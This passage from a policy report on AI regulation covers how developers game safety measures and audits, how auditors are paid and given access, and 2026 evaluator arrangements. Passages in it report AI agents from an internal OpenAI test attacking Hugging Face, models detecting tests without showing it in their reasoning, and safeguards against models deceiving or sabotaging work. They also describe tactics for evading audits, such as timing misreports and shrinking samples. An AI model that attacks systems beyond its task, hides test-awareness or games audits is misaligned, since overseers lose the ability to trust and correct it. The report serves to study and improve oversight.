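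Developers can also stay under a limit by changing how they work, not just how they count. Training data written by people costs a lot of money but uses no computing, while data written by machines is cheap but takes a lot of computing. A developer close to a limit on computing could hire more writers, and one close to a limit on cost could use more machine-written data. A law with separate thresholds for computing and cost would be harder to avoid.

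### A safety floor that lowers safety

A rule can reduce safety even if everyone obeys it and the regulator measures safety perfectly. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. In the simplest version, each company can add safety at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay for safety, and the companies share revenue equal to the final level of safety.

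Suppose they share it equally. Without regulation, the generalist adds 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. Each company gets 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49. This looks harmless, because the product was already safer than that. But the generalist can now add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work:

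- The generalist gets half of 0.49, or 0.245, and pays nothing, so it earns more than before.
- The specialist also gets 0.245 but pays 0.49², or about 0.240, so it barely breaks even.
- The final level of safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

Without the floor, the generalist would lose by doing this, because the specialist would add only 0.25 on its own and the generalist's half of the revenue would be 0.125. The floor guarantees that the specialist will make up most of the difference.

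Safety can fall by much more than 0.01. If the companies split the revenue equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies also bargain over how to share the revenue, and a floor of 0.49 again lowers safety to 0.49. They prove that in this simple version some weak floor on the specialist will lower safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share.

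Floors on both companies work much better. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final level of safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies couldn't rely on a private promise to do this, because once the generalist had paid for its part, the specialist would earn more by adding less. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

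The result is theoretical, and it depends on customers paying for safety. Customers would plausibly pay for a medical chatbot that doesn't give wrong doses, but they are much less likely to pay for a model that won't help a stranger make a weapon, since the victims aren't the customers. The American state laws also put duties on large developers, not on the companies that adapt those developers' models. The warning applies more directly to a regulator that sets a weak standard for medical chatbots and puts no duties on the company that built the underlying model.

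### Imperfect targets can still reduce harm

Gaming a measure sometimes costs more than doing the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could raise its test score by fixing flaws for $2 million or by faking the results for $1 million. If it has a 20% chance of getting caught and paying a $10 million fine, faking costs $3 million on average, so fixing the flaws is cheaper. If the chance is only 5%, faking costs $1.5 million on average, so faking is cheaper. Training a model on leaked test questions may cost very little, but inventing a year of test logs that match the company's computing bills would take a lot of work.

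Some developers will game a measure and others will improve, so a regulator should compare the result with what would have happened without the target. The English hospital targets look better on this comparison. The London School of Economics, where Bevan works, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying there is "no doubt" that they worked, because managers concentrated on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily". The 69% of patients who reported being seen within four hours could still be a big improvement on earlier years. However, the government rewarded hospitals for cutting waiting times, so the fall doesn't show whether patients were healthier, or how many suffered because a hospital had cancelled their operations.

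The multitask example supports a similar defence of imperfect targets. Rewarding a measure that ignored the more useful of two activities still achieved 36% of the possible benefit, and without a reward the developer would have done nothing. But this required the regulator to keep the reward modest. At twice the best reward, the net benefit disappeared, even though the developer was honest and did every test it reported.

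## What if the developer influences which measures the regulator sees?

A badly chosen measure still gives the regulator honest numbers if the developer reports everything it finds. In practice, the developer usually has some control over the evidence as well as over the work. It can use that control to:

- help write the standard it has to meet
- choose which of its results to report
- choose what a test or audit covers, and when it takes place
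- move its safety work towards the harms that the regulator watches

A developer can do all four without telling a lie.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that hiding bad results shouldn't work. Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can publish its score or keep quiet but can't lie. If they all keep quiet, the regulator can only assume the average, 50, so every developer that scored above 50 will publish. The silent ones now average 25, so those that scored between 25 and 50 will publish too. This continues until every developer has a reason to publish except one with the lowest possible score. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked, a regulator could treat a missing score as the worst score.

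The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know whether a score exists, because a silent developer may never have run the test. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, analysed this problem in 1985. Let p be the probability that a developer has a score, and c the score at which it gains nothing either way from publishing. The silent group contains developers with no score, who would have averaged 50, and developers who scored below c, who average c/2. A developer at the cut-off has to look the same whether it publishes or not, so c equals the average of the silent group:

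c = [50(1 − p) + (pc/100)(c/2)] / [(1 − p) + pc/100]

The solution is

c = 100 × [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p

If half of developers have run the test, those that scored below 41 don't disclose their scores, and one that scored 5 can pass for one that scored 41. The cut-off falls to 24 if 90% have run the test and to 9 if 99% have. It reaches zero only when the regulator knows that every developer has a score. A regulator can therefore learn more by requiring developers to run a specified test than by requiring them to publish whatever tests they happen to have run.

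New York City's Local Law 144 shows what happens without that knowledge. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get an independent bias audit of the tool every year and post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The missing reports don't show that the other 373 had terrible results, as the unravelling argument would imply, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might think the law doesn't apply, or might have seen the results and decided to hide them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 373 are breaking the law.

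Employers may also keep quiet about results that are only slightly bad. The city's law sets no pass mark, but a poor result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under other laws. *Null Compliance* puts the highest possible fine for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

Officials have stronger powers than a student and, if they use those powers, can investigate companies that disclose nothing. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city's agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*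 (2026) reports.

### The best of five honest tests

Suppose a developer runs a noisy safety test five times and reports only the highest score. Each score is an honest estimate, equal to the truth plus a random error, but the highest one will probably be too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of k scores overstates the truth on average by

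σ × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that an error is below x. The factor k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) describes how likely it is for one of the k errors to equal x and all the others to be lower. For five tests the integral is about 1.16, so the reported score is on average about 1.16 standard deviations too high. The last column of the table is a made-up example in which the model truly refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the test has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

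| Tests run | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Average reported refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 91.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 92.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 93.1% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 94.0% |

When a developer runs several tests and reports only the best score, much of the gain comes from the first few tests, so even a developer with a small budget can benefit. The gain is proportional to the noise in the scores, which gives the developer a reason to prefer small, unreliable tests. The best of five scores also varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation about 0.67 times as large, so the result would look reassuringly stable if the developer repeated the whole exercise.

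A regulator that knew about all five tests could subtract the expected bias or, better, average the five scores. But a developer that chooses which score to report may never mention the other four tests. The same kind of bias appears when a regulator singles out the top-scoring developer, but in that case the regulator knows how many developers it chose from.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found developers doing this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote on anonymous answers from two AI models. The organizers let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories, and they think only some developers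 knew that private testing was possible.

The researchers couldn't see the scores that companies had discarded, so as an experiment they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. Random error of this kind is why choosing the best of several versions raises the score. The margin implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage from choosing the best one is a genuine improvement. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their paper gives inconsistent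 figures, roughly 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the experiment is the better guide.

Private testing also helps a company train its models for the test, because the company collects more questions from users with each version it enters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

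Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their main proposal would still be sensible for a safety regulator. It is to publish every submitted score permanently and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but a developer could pick among safety tests in the same way.

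### Choosing coverage and timing

An employer that publishes a bias audit can still influence what it shows. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 New York audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through to the next stage, the women's ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. US agencies use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests the process may be discriminatory.

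In an earlier set of 13 audit reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. One likely reason for these good results is that employers with worse ones could decide that the law didn't cover them. Another likely reason is missing data. Suppose 40 more people apply in the example above without stating their sex, and none gets through. If all 40 were women, the women's success rate would be 40/140 instead of 40/100, and their ratio would be 0.57. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below 0.8 when they accounted for applicants with missing data.

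An employer or its auditor also has to decide what the audit covers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open whether it covers the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or part of it. For a tool that scores applicants, the rules ask what share of each group scored above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, the tool could score equal shares of men and women above the median, which gives a perfect ratio, even though hardly any women score high enough for an interview.

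Some employers and auditors also erased old results by posting each year's audit at the same web address. Unless someone had saved a copy, an applicant couldn't find out whether the tool had become more biased. Gerchick and colleagues lost one report from their dataset because it disappeared from the web before they had preserved it properly.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that has to report some rate, such as a model's error rate for one group of users, in 12 successive rounds. An auditor checks some of the rounds and flags a report if

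|reported rate − true rate| > ε + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where ε is the error the regulator tolerates, p is the reported rate and n is the number of cases behind the report. The square root allows for chance, which matters more in a small sample.

This allowance also lets a dishonest company hide a misreport by reporting fewer cases. With zero tolerance and a reported rate of 0.5, the auditor flags any gap above 0.031 if the report covers 1,000 cases, but only gaps above 0.098 if it covers 100. A company that reported 0.50 when its true rate was 0.45, a gap of 0.05, would be caught with 1,000 cases but not with 384 or fewer. A report covering only 100 of the 1,000 cases also leaves out the people in the other 900.

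A company can also avoid detection by timing its misreports. If it knows that the auditor will check every third round, then over twelve rounds it can report honestly in the four that are checked and add 0.05 to its reports in the other eight, and the auditor will find no misreports.

Burnat and Davidson tested three remedies. The table shows how each performed against the two tricks, or how it would perform given the way the simulation works.

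| Remedy | Misreporting only in unaudited rounds | Hiding behind a small sample |
|---|---|---|
| Random schedule that the auditor keeps secret | The company loses the information it needs; the auditor caught both simpler tactics in every simulation | Doesn't help, because the misreport also passes in audited rounds |
| Minimum sample of 500 cases | Doesn't help if the company knows the schedule | Catches the company at the first audit |
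| Audits in every later round once a gap exceeds 0.04 | Doesn't help, because the audited rounds show no gap | Leads to more audits, but none of them formally flags the gap |

A regulator would therefore need both the secret schedule and the minimum sample. Escalation is useful against a company that misreports in every round, since it halved misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with an audit every third round. However, a minimum sample would flag an honest company that has only 300 relevant users, and a secret schedule stops working if someone leaks it.

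One simulated company drew five estimates with a standard deviation of 0.04 and reported the highest. In the audited rounds, its reports were 0.045 too high on average. The formula predicts 1.16 × 0.04, or about 0.047.

All these results come from synthetic data. Burnat and Davidson didn't estimate how often real companies use such tricks, and they tested the secret schedule against only two simple tactics. They also gave their auditor the exact true rate in every audited round, whereas a real auditor would have to estimate it, often from records the company keeps.

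### Moving safety work to the watched harms

In the multitask model of incentives, a developer neglects work that nobody rewards. A developer can similarly neglect harms that an auditor watches less closely. In a different model, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study an auditor who can't watch every harm equally well. The auditor has limited staff to follow up on findings and must add random noise to each published statistic to protect the people in the data. A fixed privacy budget limits the statistics' overall accuracy, so making one more accurate makes the others less accurate.

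Each harm gets a visibility score, v, which is its share of the follow-up work multiplied by the accuracy of its statistic on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer knows these scores before it decides how much effort, m, to put into reducing each harm. In their worked example, effort reduces a harm from 1 to e^(−m) and costs m²/2. The developer cares about the harm that the auditor can see, plus its own costs, so for each harm it minimizes

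v·e^(−m) + m²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives m = v·e^(−m). Effort therefore rises with a harm's visibility, and an invisible harm gets none, however serious it is.

Burnat and Davidson judge an audit by its observability gap. To calculate it, they multiply each remaining harm by its importance, w, and by the part the auditor can't see, 1 − v, and then add up the results:

gap = Σ w(1 − v)e^(−m)

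The example has three harms, one of which matters three times as much as each of the others. An equal audit divides the follow-up work and the privacy budget evenly among the three. A welfare-aware audit gives the most important harm 60% of the follow-up work and 80% of the privacy budget, and gives each of the others 20% of the work and 10% of the budget.

| | Equal audit | Welfare-aware audit |
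|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the important harm | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Visibility of each lesser harm | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Effort on the important harm | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Effort on each lesser harm | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Important harm remaining | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Each lesser harm remaining | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total harm remaining, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.308 | 2.742 |

The welfare-aware audit lowers the gap by 17% but lowers the weighted harm by only 5%. If the developer hadn't reacted, the gap would have fallen slightly further, to about 2.73. So the whole improvement in the gap comes from watching the important harm more closely. Because the gap is itself a proxy, a regulator should not read this improvement as a 17% fall in harm.

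The improvement also leaves the people exposed to the lesser harms worse off, since each of those harms rises by about 14%. If all three harms mattered equally, the total would go up by about 3%. For example, the important harm might be dangerous medical advice to adults, and one of the lesser harms might be dangerous advice to a small language community. The developer would do less for that community because the auditor had announced that it would look elsewhere.

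Burnat and Davidson propose a computer search that adjusts the audit step by step, predicting the developer's reaction each time. In their main simulations, it lowered the gap by 5% to 14% compared with an equal audit when all harms mattered equally, and by 20% to 44% when some mattered more, except under the tightest privacy budget. With unequal harms, it did 13% to 20% better than dividing attention by importance. This last comparison is the most informative because it isolates the value of predicting the developer's reaction.

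To use this method, a regulator would have to know how much each safeguard costs the developer and how well it works, and the developer holds most of this information. The simulations are also synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson say nobody has tested whether real developers respond to announced audits in this way. They also assume the developer can't tamper with the statistics.

A developer may also control how much outsiders can see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes a developer selling an AI system to a business that requires a minimum level of openness to audits. More openness would cost the developer money and make penalties more likely, so it offers exactly the minimum. The business could look for problems itself, but it has less reason to if it can't easily switch suppliers.

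In Burnat and Davidson's example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the developer does nothing. The developer reduces this to 37% if switching is expensive and to 27% if it is fairly cheap. If switching is cheap and the developer also faces a strong independent audit, the developer eliminates the harm. The developer is equally open in all three cases, so a regulator that measured openness would see no difference between a 37% chance of harm and none. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and warn that an audit done mainly for show would do little.

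### Writing the standard

The standard may be the most powerful of the four levers because it determines what counts as good evidence. Industry lobbying helped shape New York City's definition of the hiring tools that need an audit, according to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. If a company's tool falls outside that definition, the company does not need an audit and so has no reason to manipulate one.

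Bank regulators have gone further and let banks measure their own risk. Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could use its own models, with its supervisor's approval, to estimate how likely its borrowers were to default. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital against the loan. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared German loans under this approach with loans under the older, simpler rules. The banks' models underestimated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans under the new approach defaulted more often, even though banks held less capital against them.

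Some of the error could be honest mistakes, but the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The researchers could show this because loan defaults, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough to count.

AI developers can also change a standard after they have published it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework in which it had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one get ahead. The new policy also provides for regular reports on risk, so outsiders may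 learn more than before. However, continuing development without such a lead would no longer count as a breach. California requires developers to publish and justify major changes to their frameworks, but not to keep their old commitments. A regulator that compared Anthropic's compliance before and after February would therefore be measuring it against two different standards.

A developer may also interpret its own framework in a way that suits it, without changing the text. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the group said the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied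 that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it didn't think this model could.

The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI's staff may always have intended the company's reading. But the company wrote the ambiguous sentence, ran the tests of how long the model could work alone, and decided what the results meant. An auditor would report full compliance under OpenAI's reading and a violation under the Midas Project's, even though the model and its safeguards would be the same in both cases.

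## Does it matter who audits and who pays?

An auditor that hopes to keep a developer as a client has a reason to report what the developer wants to hear. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will create this problem, because each developer hires its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired their own auditors, and an experiment there tested what happened when the auditors no longer depended on the factories.

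### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat required many polluting factories to get regular environmental audits. Each factory chose an auditor, agreed a fee and paid it. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they picked at random:

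1. Each factory got a randomly assigned auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking samples and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent technicians went back to some factories, chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't.

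The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The researchers measured pollution in a separate survey, so this result doesn't depend on what the auditors reported.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Every factory in the new system had random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements at the same time. Auditors began to be paid for accuracy a year later, but by then technicians had already been checking their work for a year. A government that copied only central payment might get a much smaller effect. The improvement probably didn't come from finding more honest auditors, since some worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one.

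Pollution is also unusually easy to check. A technician can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. An AI regulator could rerun a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but it couldn't do the same for an auditor's opinion that a company's safeguards are adequate.

### Credit ratings

Opinions that nobody can check straight away are closer to credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the main American agencies started charging bond issuers instead. Moody's switched before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which did so in 1974.

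Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from those of Moody's. They rose only on bonds where S&P had a stronger motive to please the issuer, such as those that would bring in larger fees. That pattern is hard to explain if S&P had simply decided its old ratings were too strict.

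A rating agency's reputation should discourage it from giving generous ratings, since investors will ignore an agency that is often wrong. But the mistakes can take years to appear. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it gave that rating that year were later downgraded. The fees can't explain all of this, because many people who had nothing to gain from a high rating didn't expect the housing crash either.

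An auditor's opinion on catastrophic risk from AI would be even harder to check than a credit rating, because it might be wrong for a decade without a catastrophe happening. Reputation is therefore likely to protect the public less from a lenient AI auditor than from a lenient rating agency.

### What different kinds of access can show

Even an honest auditor can judge only the evidence it sees. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework, and sorts the evidence into four kinds. The table applies these to a developer that promises to block requests for help with biological weapons. The last two columns are this report's judgement and don't come from the paper.

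| Kind of evidence | Examples | What a reviewer could conclude | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organization charts | The company has a policy, and someone is responsible for it | Whether the company has put it into practice |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Staff have instructions for building and running a filter | Whether they follow the instructions |
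| Operational | Staff interviews, outside enquiries | Staff say that they run the filter, and their accounts agree | Whether the filter stops a determined attacker |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code, the model itself | The filter is running, and it stops a certain share of the reviewer's attacks | Whether it stops attacks that the reviewer didn't try |

A review of documents can't establish that a safeguard works. Two companies could have identical documents for their filters, but one of the filters might miss any request in Welsh. A reviewer would find this out only by sending it a request in Welsh.

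Homewood and colleagues offer three versions of their review. In the most comprehensive, an accounting firm and specialists use all four kinds of evidence every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence. The company delays no actions and discloses only that a review took place, so a company that failed could still truthfully announce that it had been reviewed.

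The comprehensive version has drawbacks too. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and a thief who obtained a model's weights through a careless reviewer could do a lot of damage. Even this version checks only compliance with the framework. In Homewood and colleagues' account, a separate "adequacy" review covers whether the framework itself is good enough.

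In their 2026 proposal for auditing the leading developers, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence a finding deserves:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
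- **Level 3** takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers more of its systems and processes. It isn't yet feasible.
- **Level 4** could rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Higher levels need deeper access, such as to the model's internals and training records. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Levels 3 and 4 aren't available today, so even the best current audit depends partly on the developer's honesty.

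The proposal also addresses Goodhart's law, mostly by giving auditors more discretion. Auditors would choose their own metrics instead of confirming the company's, change the scope when they find something odd, and protect their criteria against gaming. They would also check that a test measures what it claims to and resembles real use. These precautions are sensible, but Brundage and colleagues haven't shown that they work for AI, and they admit that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. Discretion also makes auditors' independence more important, because they could choose easy metrics. Several of the co-authors work at organizations that evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if governments adopted the proposal.

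Auditors' access matters more as models get better at detecting tests. Apollo Research (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, argues that outsiders need to examine a model's internal workings to find out whether it has detected a test, because its written reasoning may not show this. Apollo has an interest in getting more access, but its argument is sound.

Even full access wouldn't ensure that test results apply outside the test's specific settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, described this difficulty in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

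### The evaluators in late 2026

The organizations that do these audits are mostly small nonprofits. The best known is METR, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). It says it takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, so OpenAI presumably did not pay for the Hugging Face review. But the companies give METR access to their models and large amounts of free use for testing. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both, as a paying client could withdraw a fee.

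Money isn't METR's only constraint. It has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* For the Hugging Face review, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and their own report acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

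In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, comes fairly close to that. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

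OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether they can see more.
- OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends.
- OpenAI pays for the computing, but Transluce accepts no fee.
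- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge the gaps. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, since the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. A committee could still act on the full report, but the public wouldn't know which findings it had ignored.

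OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) reasonably concludes that the programme is welcome but falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

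### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face review. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which "was his job". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its corporate interests. Their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

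OpenAI denied this. It said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described, but didn't say what the breach was.

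The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to fire people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But even if OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, because they can't tell exactly what the three did wrong.

The terms of the November agreements may add to the problem. NPR reported that Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and that they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Still, an engineer who wanted to report that her manager had skipped a test would probably not want the company to know beforehand.

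### After a bad finding

An accurate audit reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. In Gujarat, audit reports went to a regulator with the power to punish factories. Most AI evaluations in 2026 lead to a publication or to a recommendation that the developer can ignore.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. A September paper she co-wrote warns of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competition. For example, OpenAI could easily afford a compulsory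 $20 million audit, but the cost could stop a new rival.

The paper also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. CDT warns in its summary of *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A developer could cite a clean audit for biological risk when asked about its hiring tool, even though the auditor never examined that tool.

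### Paying auditors to find failures

Governments could also give private auditors a financial reason to look harder, for example by paying them a bounty for each failure they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how bounties could backfire, using a model from evolutionary game theory in which companies and private regulators copy whatever strategies have worked best. Developers can learn how thorough their auditor is, and if they behave safely only when it is thorough, a thorough auditor finds no failures and earns no bounties.

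One recommendation is to pay auditors unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. In an example with invented numbers, a careful audit costs $2 million more than a careless one, and the government discovers half of the failures that auditors miss. The government either pays the auditor a $10 million bounty for finding a failure or pays a $10 million fee that the auditor loses if the government discovers a failure the auditor missed.

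| | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Behaves safely | Cuts corners |
| Failures the auditor finds | 0 | 0 |
| Auditor's earnings with the bounty | −$2 million | $0 |
| Auditor's average earnings with the fee | $8 million | $5 million |

With the bounty, careful auditors lose money and careless ones take over the market. With the fee, care pays as long as the chance that the government discovers a missed failure, d, is high enough. If F is the fee and c is the extra cost of a careful audit, the careful auditor earns F − c and the careless one earns F(1 − d) on average. Care therefore pays if

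d > c/F

In the example, the government has to discover more than 20% of missed failures. This may be possible for a filter that the government can test itself, but it is much harder for a flaw that would only show up in a catastrophe.

The fee also isn't enough if developers choose their auditors, because a developer that wants to cut corners will pick a careless one. That auditor would earn $5 million, and a careful auditor would earn nothing if no developer hired it. An auditor could also protect its fee by reporting a failure everywhere it looked. Gujarat avoided this problem by paying auditors for accuracy, so they lost as much for a reading that was too high as for one that was too low.

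AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals that let developers choose among licensed private auditors, and proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer would risk its own money on its assessment, so it should want to find dangerous flaws. But its losses are capped at the policy limit, so insurance has the same weakness as liability when the harm is too large to pay for.

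### Independence and closeness

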